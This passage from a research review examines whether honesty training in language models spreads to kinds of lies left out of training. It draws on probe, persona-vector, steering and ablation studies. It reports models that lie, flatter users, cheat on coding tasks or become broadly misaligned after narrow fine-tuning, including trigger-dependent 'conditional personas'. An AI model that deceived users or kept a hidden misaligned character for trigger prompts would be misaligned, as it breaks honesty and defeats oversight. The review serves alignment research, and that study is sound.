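The overlap between two kinds of lie can change during post-training, which turns a base model that only predicts text into an assistant. Transfer between sycophantic lying and the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 in base models but 0.62 and 0.59 in chat models, so post-training made sycophantic lying less like other falsehoods in the models' representations. In the Qwen2.5 models, the overlap fell only with much stronger regularisation of the probes, so the result depends partly on how the probes are fitted.

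Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they haven't shown that it causes sycophancy. The change matters for honesty training whatever its cause, because the gradient rule depends on overlapping activations. If post-training can separate the activations for two kinds of lie, an overlap measured before honesty training may not last through it.

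Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, disputes how different sycophancy is from other falsehoods. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts separated false statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three chat or base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, though only 0.61 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. However, in the training prompts the user proposed an answer and asked "Am I correct?", and the probes learned to tell wrong proposals from right ones before the model replied. This task is closer to detecting a false statement in the prompt than to detecting that the model has abandoned its own answer.

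Pandey also found that training doesn't always change these overlaps. Preference training against sycophancy reduced it from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B. Transfer from sycophancy to false statements changed by less than 0.03 in both. This doesn't contradict the drop from base to chat models, because full post-training is a very different intervention from a short run on 1,000 examples. But it shows that a model can become much less sycophantic while a probe still detects falsehood in the same way.

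### Partial transfer that depends on the lie

On the spectrum view, honesty training should transfer to other lies in proportion to what they share with the lies in training. Suppose the honesty direction for refund lies has unit length. A general truth component makes up 20% of its squared length, a component common to all customer-service lies makes up 30%, and a component specific to refunds makes up 50%. The direction for lies about delivery dates has the same two shared components plus one specific to delivery dates, so its cosine with the refund direction is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The direction for lies about hacking shares only the general component, so its cosine with the refund direction is 0.2.

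Under the same assumptions as before, cutting refund lies from 50% to 1% would also cut the delivery lie from 50% to 9% and the hacking lie from 50% to 28.5%. A sycophantic lie that shares nothing with refund lies would stay at 50%. The ordinary cosine is the right measure here because it compares differences between average activations, while the Mahalanobis cosine compares the weights of trained probes.

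Training on more varied lies should help, because the parts specific to each lie partly cancel while the shared parts add up. But if the general direction is only a sum of specific ones, variety protects only against the kinds of lie that developers include. And if the steering result for facts also holds for lies, even a genuinely general component may do little to change behaviour. Most of the transfer would then come from the narrower directions, which a lie left out of training is least likely to share.

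## The case that training spreads through a learned character

On the learned-character view, a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of speaker, and training it on honest answers makes it more likely to answer as a truthful one. A truthful speaker wouldn't lie about refunds or hacking, so training against one kind of lie could also reduce the other, even if the two don't share a direction in the model.

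A simple formula captures the idea:

odds of an untruthful speaker = prior odds × evidence from the prompt

The evidence is how strongly the prompt suggests an untruthful speaker over a truthful one. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1 and everyday prompts are neutral, so the model answers as an untruthful speaker half the time. On a rare prompt, the evidence favours the untruthful speaker by 99 to 1. If training cuts the rate on everyday prompts to 1% by lowering the prior, it divides the odds by 99 on every prompt, and the rate on the rare prompt drops from 99% to 50%. Measured in log-odds, training reduces the rare lie as much as everyday lies, compared with 20% as much in the earlier worked example.

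But training could get the same result on everyday prompts by teaching the model that those prompts call for a truthful speaker. The rare prompt would then stay at 99%, and nothing in the training data would show the difference.

### Truthful and untruthful speakers

The web contains text from sources ranging from public health agencies to conspiracy sites. None is right about everything, but reliable sources tend to share features such as a formal style. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models group reliable sources into a truthful "persona". This grouping helps a model predict the rest of a text, as in the theory of Ravfogel and colleagues.

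They tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. They fine-tuned it on 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA and tested it on the remaining 164. The questions are factually unrelated: learning that blood type doesn't affect personality is no help with a question about climate. They also tested it on 83 questions about other misconceptions, from a collection called BigBench. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers:

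| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, model grader | TruthfulQA, human graders | BigBench, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 32 | 54 |
| Truthful answers | 74 | 58 | 59 |
| Untruthful answers | 10 | 7 | 31 |
| TriviaQA | 24 | 15 | 45 |
| MS MARCO | 38 | 21 | 49 |

The last two rows are controls that used ordinary questions and answers that don't invite misconceptions. These controls didn't make the model more truthful, so practice at answering questions can't explain the jump from 39% to 74%. The gain also appeared in whole categories of TruthfulQA that the researchers left out of training, and a quarter of the training data was enough to produce it.

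The evidence from the second benchmark is much weaker. Its figures have error bars of about ±10 points, so the rise from 54% to 59% could easily be chance, though the fall to 31% is clear. The gain may be small partly because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer, which Joshi and colleagues mention in a footnote. A model that had only learned to say "no" more often would do well on new TruthfulQA questions and gain less elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues also didn't check whether Alpaca knew the right answers, so its untruthful answers may be errors rather than lies.

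A probe on the question alone, before Alpaca began to answer, weakly predicted whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, peaked at about 0.65. The signal comes early enough to influence the answer, but it may only reflect the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

### Arithmetic with honest and dishonest agents

Joshi and colleagues trained small four-layer models from scratch on made-up arithmetic to find out what in the training text makes truthfulness spread. Each operator has a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction, so its true result on 3 and 2 would be 5 and its false result 1. Every equation begins with the name of the agent who wrote it. A truthful agent uses the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful one at most 20%.

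In the first version, agents A and B are truthful about all four operators and C is untruthful about all four. Four more agents, D to G, appear with only the first three operators. G is truthful about those three and D is untruthful. When the model completed these agents' equations with the fourth operator, it favoured the true answer for G and the false one for D.

The second version changed only agents A, B and C. Each was now truthful about just two operators, with little overlap between agents, so the data no longer contained a consistently truthful group. The model favoured the false answer for G on the fourth operator, even though G was as truthful as before on the other three. The agent most similar to G happened to be wrong about the fourth operator.

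So truthfulness spread to the new operator only when the data contained agents who were truthful about everything. For honesty training to spread to lies about hidden goals in the same way, the huge amounts of text that a model learns to predict in pretraining would have to include speakers who are honest about their own motives as well as about facts.

Probes at the equals sign could read both the true and the false answer, whichever kind of agent wrote the equation. Their accuracy was 79% to 100%, compared with 24% to 48% for the answers to unrelated operations. The model apparently computed both answers, then picked the one that suited the agent. If large models lie this way, honesty training only has to change which answer they pick. However, the small model was given the agent's name, whereas a large model has to infer the speaker from the text.

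### From insecure code to dishonesty

Training in the opposite direction gives stronger evidence that a character can spread. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. In conversations unrelated to code, the model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced it. A reward is a number and carries far less information than a text to imitate, so they suggest that this training draws on a representation the model already has. Some models trained with these rewards mentioned a "bad boy persona"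 in the reasoning they wrote before answering.

To find that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder to see which features became more active after fine-tuning, then steered with the 1,000 that had increased most. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

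Dishonesty is only partly a trait of this character. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't reduce its accuracy, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce it. Models trained to cheat on coding tasks became more deceptive even though they scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured dishonesty directly with MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. A failure on MASK is therefore close to a lie in the sense used here. On one part of the benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B scored 57 for honesty after fine-tuning on correct maths and 34 after fine-tuning on wrong maths. The scores were 55 after correct medical advice and 38 after wrong medical advice. On another part, which asks for disinformation, the model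 scored higher for honesty after wrong maths than after correct maths.

They then mixed bad medical advice into an ordinary instruction dataset. Their headline result, that 1% of bad data can reduce honesty by more than 20%, comes from Qwen2.5 7B, whose MASK score fell by 25% relative to the unmodified model. For Llama the drop was 8%. On a second benchmark, DeceptionBench, the percentage of deceptive replies changed as follows:

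| Share of bad medical advice | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.9 | 21.7 |
| 0% | 25.7 | 18.9 |
| 2% | – | 22.8 |
| 5% | 21.1 | 25.0 |
| 10% | 26.0 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 23.5 | 26.3 |
| 30% | 30.6 | – |
| 50% | 26.7 | – |

Qwen's rate rises steadily, but Llama's goes up and down and is lowest with 5% bad data. The percentages imply a test of about 180 cases, so Qwen's increase from 18.9% to 22.8% amounts to seven more deceptive replies, which could be chance. The sycophancy rate listed for the unmodified Qwen model, 69.76%, is probably a misprint, because only about 7% would fit its total.

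Small shares of bad data can therefore make some models less honest, but the 1% figure is not a general threshold. Bad data also made a larger model less honest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice lowered its MASK honesty from 56% to 46%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector from the original model raised its honesty to between 75% and 79%, depending on the method. The same steering lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 41% to between 21% and 24%, which is another sign that dishonesty and general misalignment are partly separate.

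### Measuring a character with persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a simpler way to track such changes. The model answers the same questions under two opposite instructions, for example to be evil and to be harmless, and a judge model discards replies that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait. The persona vector is the usual difference between the average activations for the two sets of replies, taken at one layer.

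Fine-tuning shifts the model's activations, and the part of the shift that lies along the vector is

v · (average activation after − average activation before) / |v|

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports Chen and colleagues' finding that narrow fine-tuning causes broad shifts of this kind, which can account for emergent misalignment. A developer could therefore watch for a shift towards dishonesty during training without having to sample a lie. But the two instructions used to derive a persona vector differ in more than the trait, so the vector can pick up unrelated features, as the probes for lying picked up compliance.

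Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If the added vector already makes the model sycophantic, the model can fit sycophantic training answers without learning much of the trait. Developers could use a dishonesty vector this way when their data might contain unnoticed lies, though this wouldn't remove lies the model already tells.

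In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found that preventative steering works only partly. They fine-tuned three models on data that made them sycophantic or prone to making up facts (hallucination). Without steering, the trait scores rose to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest preventative steering they tried, the scores were still 28% to 76% for sycophancy and 70% to 95% for hallucination.

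In Qwen2.5 7B, the hallucination vector reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 72% to 4%, while the hallucination score stayed at 77%. Much of this reduction may come from reversing damage done by the fine-tuning, since the hallucination data seem to have weakened the models' refusals. Weaker refusals would fit a character that spreads from making things up to helping with harm, but the result also means that a vector's name is a poor guide to what it controls. Each result comes from a single run.

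Persona vectors appear early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted them at 17 stages of OLMo 3 7B's pretraining. Unfinished models don't follow instructions, so the researchers described a person called Alex who had a given trait and asked what Alex would do. Vectors from later stages worked better, but those extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining still steered the finished assistant, even though their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3.

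The findings mostly held for a second model, Apertus 8B, although its early vectors for evil had almost no effect after post-training. They support the idea that pretraining teaches a model many characters and post-training selects among them, which Samuel Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah call the persona selection model. If so, honesty training probably makes a dishonest character less likely to appear without erasing it. But the study covered only evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour, and honesty may behave differently.

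### A character that fades with distance

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes a model's character more on some prompts than on others, which suggests that it doesn't simply replace the old character with a new one. For each test prompt, they measured how far its activation in the original model was from the average activation of the fine-tuning prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful data and had another model rate its answers for evil. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and rating was −0.73, so prompts further from the training data tended to get less evil answers. The correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

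When Li and colleagues instead told unmodified models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, and they conclude that emergent misalignment isn't an evil persona. But the correlations ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another, so a prompted persona isn't uniform either. Changing the format of the training data while keeping its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by about half. Li and colleagues also dispute that misaligned models share a direction.

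These results rule out a single evil character that the model adopts on every prompt, but not characters that depend on the prompt. Prompts that resemble the training data may serve as evidence for the character learned there. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning predict where misalignment will appear. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two alternatives to the persona account, one based on the intent that the data imply and the other on the training process. Whatever the cause, the effects of training fade on prompts less like the training data, so honesty training may do less to prevent unsampled lies, which may occur in rare situations far from that data.

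Some traits fade much less than others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to be sycophantic or to give unsafe advice, and compared how often the trait appeared inside and outside the training subject. They found that

Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 1% becomes −2.33), and α and β are constants for each pair of subjects. Different models and training settings fell on roughly the same line. Sycophancy spread almost completely: a model that was sycophantic about law was about equally sycophantic about finance. Unsafe advice spread less, and the slope β depended on which layers the researchers trained. From medicine to do-it-yourself, it was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last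 three.

If honesty training lowered lying rates along the same lines, cutting the rate of a lie from 50% to 1% in one subject would cut a 50% rate in the other to 7% with the steeper slope and 19% with the shallower one. Developers who want honesty to spread might then do better to train early layers. But Mukherjee and colleagues only trained models to acquire bad traits. The subjects they tested were also all forms of advice, and flattery may spread easily because it is a style that fits any answer.

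### Is honesty as easy to spread as dishonesty?

By human grading in Joshi and colleagues' experiments, truthful fine-tuning raised the log-odds of a truthful answer by 1.09 on TruthfulQA and by 0.21 on BigBench, so about 20% of the effect carried over. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered the log-odds by 1.87 and 0.98, so about 53% carried over. The comparison is rough, and with only 83 questions in the BigBench test, the true shares could be equal, but the results give no reason to assume that honesty spreads as easily as dishonesty.

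Dishonesty also looks easier to spread than honesty because most models start out fairly honest. If a model lies 1% of the time, raising its log-odds of lying by 3 brings the rate to 17%, while lowering them by the same amount brings it to 0.05%. A test with a few hundred questions would detect only the increase.

The best evidence that good behaviour spreads comes from repairing misaligned models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and fine-tuned it on just 120 examples. Secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, and correct health advice, a different subject, reduced it to 0.5%. However, the model had behaved well until shortly before, so the repair may only have restored its old character. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with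 secure code, so training on another subject suppressed the misaligned character but left more of the habit of writing insecure code.

In Hu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning Llama on correct code, maths or medical advice lowered its deception rate from 27% to between 22% and 25%. These small drops fit the idea that training spreads through a learned character, but the data weren't designed to teach honesty, unlike the data researchers use to fine-tune Claude and GPT models to be honest.

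### One character for common prompts, another for rare ones

A model that behaves well on ordinary prompts can still misbehave on prompts that resemble its bad training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were for fish and contained poison, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip".

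They saw a larger effect when they mixed insecure code with helpful and harmless conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when the questions came with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. Dubiński and colleagues say such models have "conditional personas". In terms of the formula, training had changed the evidence that a prompt provides but left the dishonest or harmful character available.

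A similar split can appear after training on lies. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, always with an instruction to do so. This method, called inoculation prompting, is meant to keep the model from becoming a liar in general, since the instruction already explains the lies. But when the same instruction preceded unrelated questions, 22% of the answers were misaligned. The rate was 12% when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning. In that case, similar and opposite instructions no longer triggered misalignment.

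These mixed datasets reward a model for keeping two characters, because the cue predicts which one the next example needs. If the rare lie never appears in the data, ordinary honesty training neither rewards nor penalises keeping two characters, so a model that already has a second one might keep it.

Dubiński and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts. When the prompt included the Python instruction that acted as the trigger, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, or about 4,000 per million, compared with about 25% in the mixed-data models. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have extended to prompts with the trigger, though some misalignment remained.

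## Whether behaviour and training run through the directions that probes find

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. For example, Orgad and colleagues' probe picked out right answers that the model usually missed. Honesty training can spread along a direction to lies that weren't sampled in training only if the model uses that direction and training acts on it. To test this, researchers have to intervene on the direction.

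### Three ways to interfere

Steering tests whether a direction can change behaviour. If adding an honesty direction makes a model stop lying, later layers must respond to it. But the added vector may be much larger than anything the model produces by itself, so the model's ordinary lies could have another cause. Any large disturbance can also change an answer, so researchers compare the result with the effect of adding a random vector of the same size.

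Researchers can test whether a behaviour depends on a direction by ablating it, which means removing it from the model's activations as the model runs. If the model then lies less often, it was probably relying on that direction. If nothing changes, the model may still have used the direction, because another one can carry the same information.

Ablation during training tests whether a lesson spreads through the direction. Researchers remove the direction from the activations throughout training and put it back for testing. Let θ be the direction, scaled to length 1, and let h be the activation for a common lie. During training, the next weight matrix receives h − (θ · h)θ instead of h. With matching backward signals, the effect of the update on a rare lie with activation h′ is then proportional to

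h · h′ − (θ · h)(θ · h′)

In the earlier worked example, h was (1, 2, 0) for the common lie, h′ was (1, 0, 3) for the rare one, and the truth component was the first coordinate. Ablating that component reduces the overlap between the two lies from 1 to 0, while the common lie's overlap with itself only falls from 5 to 4. Training would still work on the common lie but would no longer affect the rare one. If the two lies shared some other component, part of the effect on the rare lie would remain.

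### Steering towards truth

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They trained a probe on each head's output and selected the K heads whose probes were most accurate. While the model wrote its answer, they shifted the output of each selected head by

α σ θ

where θ is the head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α sets the strength. Multiplying by σ keeps the shift in proportion to the head's normal variation. For θ, *Inference-Time Intervention* considers both the probe's weights and the difference between the average activations for true and false answers.

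The steering method raised Alpaca's truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. Joshi and colleagues got a similar gain by fine-tuning Alpaca, whereas steering did not change its weights. However, stronger steering made the model less helpful, and a model can score as truthful on TruthfulQA by declining to answer. The directions also came from TruthfulQA answers, and Liu and colleagues later found that probes trained on that benchmark did little better than guessing on other data.

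Li, Patel and colleagues suggest that models may represent how likely a statement is to be true even when they produce falsehoods. Their result fits this idea, but it doesn't show that Alpaca had been lying, because steering could also help a model choose a less familiar fact over a popular misconception.

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues steered a model with an honesty direction derived from contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest. Adding the direction made the model more honest, and subtracting it made the model lie. This changed whether the model itself told the truth, whereas Marks and Tegmark's interventions changed a model's verdict on a statement in its prompt. But a vector derived from an instruction may work the same way as the instruction, in which case the experiment shows only that the model can follow an instruction to be honest.

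### Detecting deception and controlling it

That problem makes it important to test steering on lies that nobody asked for. Luikham (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 70B in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*. Each prompt gave the model a scenario and a fact, then asked a question about the fact. In the instructed setting, the prompt also told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous setting, the scenario only gave the model a reason to deceive, and GPT-4.1 mini sorted the replies. The deception was either fabrication or omission. Only fabrication necessarily involves a lie as defined here, since a model can leave out a fact without saying anything false.

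Probes that read the reply and were trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999. The best result in the other direction was 0.918. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect it can also detect the more obvious instructed kind.

Steering gave a different ranking. The table shows average deception scores, which GPT-4.1 mini assigned on a scale from 0 to 100. Luikham took each direction from the last token of the prompt and subtracted it to reduce deception or added it to increase deception. For instructed prompts, he subtracted it when the model had been told to deceive and added it when the model had been told to be honest.

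| Setting and type | Without steering | Instructed direction, subtracted / added | Spontaneous direction, subtracted / added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 / 84.8 | 3.6 / 45.9 |
| Spontaneous omission | 49.7 | 17.4 / 75.5 | 14.0 / 87.8 |
| Instructed fabrication | 92.8 if told to deceive, 0.0 if told to be honest | 6.9 / 78.3 | 37.8 / 22.4 |
| Instructed omission | 80.2 if told to deceive, 1.1 if told to be honest | 14.3 / 82.1 | 40.2 / 80.9 |

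The instructed direction was generally stronger, though the spontaneous one did slightly better on spontaneous omissions. Because the model seldom fabricated spontaneously, Luikham also analysed the scenarios where it did separately. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of those replies honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and 35% for random directions. The result for random directions shows that part of the effect comes from disturbing or resampling the reply. The percentages suggest there were only 29 such scenarios.

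Directions from the last token of the prompt steered best, but a probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception at that token had an AUROC of only 0.604. One possible reason is that Luikham scaled all the directions to the same length. Scaling up an average difference that is too small to classify individual replies can still give it a strong effect on the model's behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can control spontaneous deception, but not that the model's deception normally depends on it.

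The predicted spread of honesty training also depends on the token where the directions are measured. At layer 35, the fabrication directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 in the reply but only 0.05 at the last token of the prompt. Under the matched-pair assumptions, cutting one kind of fabrication from 50% to 1% would cut the other from 50% to 8% if the similarity is 0.52, but only to 44% if it is 0.05. A penalty on a word acts only through the activations before it, so a probe on the finished reply could overestimate how far training will spread.

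A direction that works for detection can also fail to control behaviour, or even have the opposite of the intended effect. When Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues steered with their general truth direction, wrong answers became slightly more likely. These results make the second of the four conditions plausible for some honesty directions, but a good probe doesn't guarantee that it holds.

### A shared direction in misaligned models

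The best-developed experiments on whether training acts through a direction concern emergent misalignment, not honesty. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow sets of harmful advice. They found a direction for each model by subtracting its average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. The directions were very similar across models, with most cosine similarities above 0.8, and removing one model's direction from others suppressed their misalignment. If the shared-direction view is right about honesty, separate honesty training runs on different examples should likewise all change the same direction.

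But the similarity depends heavily on the training data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, Li, Dai and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. In Qwen2.5 32B, training on the same medical advice rewritten as code produced a direction with a similarity of only 0.46 to the original.

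They also tested these directions by ablating them. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a milder failure of transfer in another Qwen2.5 32B model trained on bad medical advice. Ablating its own direction reduced misalignment from 21% to 10%, while ablating the direction from insecure code didn't remove it.

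Some of the high similarities may also reflect how activations vary in general. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, the directions for financial and sports advice had a cosine similarity of 0.57. This fell to 0.04 when they rescaled the activations to vary equally in every direction. After rescaling, the highest similarity between datasets was 0.27, for code and medical advice, compared with at least 0.75 between separate training runs on the same code. These directions therefore look partly shared, which fits the spectrum view better than the idea of a single direction.

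Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for attention heads that misaligned models have in common. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5 3B on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from a misaligned model into the original model, and measured how far this moved an activation at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads they compared, three were among the five with the largest effect for all three models. If each model's top five were chosen at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three lists would be about one in a thousand.

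To test whether the heads mattered, they gave the top five heads in each misaligned model the outputs they would have had in the original. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers:

| Training data | No change | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

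The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When their outputs were replaced with those from another misaligned model, the heads kept on average between 59% and 119% of their effect on how strongly the model preferred a misaligned answer. This goes further than finding similar directions, because it suggests that separate training runs changed the same components in similar ways. However, each test used only nine prompts. All three datasets also consisted of advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on insecure code would share these heads.

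### Why training may take the general route

A model trained on bad medical advice can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned on other topics. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues achieved this narrow solution, but they had to add a penalty for changing the model's other answers. The general solution, in which the model becomes misaligned on other topics too, fitted the training data with lower loss and was less sensitive to small disturbances, so ordinary training tended to find it first.

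Drake and Eberstadt measured how the loss changes along a misaligned persona direction in Qwen2.5 32B. Before fine-tuning, moving along this direction reduced the loss on both insecure code (slope −0.52) and secure code (−0.37), so only part of the reduction was specific to insecure code. After they fine-tuned all the weights, the slope on insecure code was about −0.004. They think the model had by then learned the coding task separately, so the persona no longer helped.

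The number of independent directions in which training could change the weights also affected the outcome. In LoRA, the rank of the update sets this number. After training on insecure code, 10.4% of answers were misaligned at rank 1, 1.3% at rank 64, and 0.3% when Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights. With medical advice, training all the weights still produced about 22% misaligned answers.

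If honesty training works in a similar way, it should spread when general honesty is the easiest way to fit the training examples. If training can change many directions, the model might instead learn a separate rule for refunds. But these experiments taught models bad behaviour, so they don't show that general honesty is easier to learn than honesty about one subject, especially in a model that is already honest most of the time.

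### Removing a direction during training

Helena Casademunt and colleagues directly tested whether training works through particular directions in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). They fine-tuned a model and used principal components or sparse autoencoders to look for directions that represented unwanted concepts. They then repeated the fine-tuning on the same data with those directions ablated, and tested the new model without the ablation. Drake and Eberstadt report that this reduced misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and sixfold in Mistral Small 24B.

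This is good evidence that the broad effects depended on the removed directions, though it would be less convincing if the new model had failed to learn from the insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt checked for this in their own version, which removed only one persona direction. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random direction. Removing the persona direction seems to have prevented much of the broader misalignment while leaving most of the insecure coding in place, though each figure comes from a single run.

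Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a larger but less selective effect in Qwen2.5 14B. He extracted directions from the model before harmful fine-tuning by having it read identical answers attributed to speakers described as reckless or cautious. Ablating these directions during fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while ablating random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the reckless directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

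But the ablated model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training data, and its score for doing so fell from 0.90 to zero. This may be because giving reckless advice on one subject requires the reckless character. If a model doesn't learn the narrow lesson, its good behaviour elsewhere is little evidence of how that lesson would have spread.

Ablating the directions while running the fine-tuned model removed only 36% of the misalignment. So a direction can matter more for learning a behaviour than for producing it, and researchers need to test the two separately.

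Nadaf also restricted the weight updates so that the model could use the directions but the trained matrices couldn't learn to write along them. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. The model could still learn to read the directions in a new way or to influence them indirectly. These runs also trained fewer matrices than the runs that ablated activations, so the two sets of results aren't exactly comparable.

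Pushing against a direction is riskier than removing it. When Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the persona direction while training Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 24% to 50%, whereas subtracting random directions slightly reduced it. They think training overcompensated for the subtraction, the reverse of the effect that preventative steering relies on. Penalties can also fail because the model learns the trait through other directions, which Nadaf says happened when Chen and colleagues tried penalising movement along a persona vector.

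### The missing test for honesty

Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test for a truth or honesty direction. Liu and colleagues showed that an existing truth direction remained useful after they trained a model to judge answers, but they didn't ablate it during training or measure lying. The evidence that training spreads through directions therefore comes from work on misalignment, and it supports the same claim about honesty only by analogy.

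The missing experiment would start with a model that tells several kinds of lie and demonstrably knows the truth in each case. Researchers would find an honesty direction from activations before each lie begins, leaving one kind of lie out of both the search and the training. They would then train copies of the model against a common lie in three ways: normally, with the honesty direction ablated, and with the ablation applied to a random direction that carries about as much of the activation. The final test would run all the copies without ablation.

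Suppose both lies start at 50%, and the results are:

| Training | Common lie | Lie left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | 10% |
| Random direction ablated | 1% | 10% |
| Honesty direction ablated | 1% | 40% |

Normal training lowered the log-odds of the left-out lie by 2.20. With the honesty direction ablated, they fell by only 0.41. The share of the transfer that depended on the direction is

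1 − 0.41 / 2.20 ≈ 0.81

or about 81%. If the left-out lie also fell to 10% with the honesty direction ablated, the transfer must have been able to use another route. If the common lie stayed at 50%, as the trained behaviour disappeared in Nadaf's experiment, the test would show nothing about transfer.

Removing one direction may not rule out a shared representation, since Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found five general truth directions. Researchers could remove them one after another and see when the transfer stops. They could also repeat the experiment with a persona vector for dishonesty. If removing that vector stopped the transfer and removing the truth directions didn't, the learned-character view would have much better support than it has now.

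The training answers would also need to be carefully matched for features such as length. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao and colleagues found that misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few aligned examples. They then identified a length difference in the aligned answers, and once they corrected for it, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. If honest answers were systematically shorter than lies, an honesty experiment could likewise measure the spread of a writing style instead of honesty.

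## Whether honesty training on some lies reduces others

The most direct test of whether honesty training spreads is to train a model against some lies and measure how often it tells others. The training data must leave out the kind of lie being measured, and there must be evidence that the model knows the truth when it tells that lie. The experiment also needs a control run on unrelated data, since any further training might change how often the model lies. Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuning on truthful answers included this control but gave no evidence of what the model knew. Several experiments since 2025 have come closer to meeting all three requirements.

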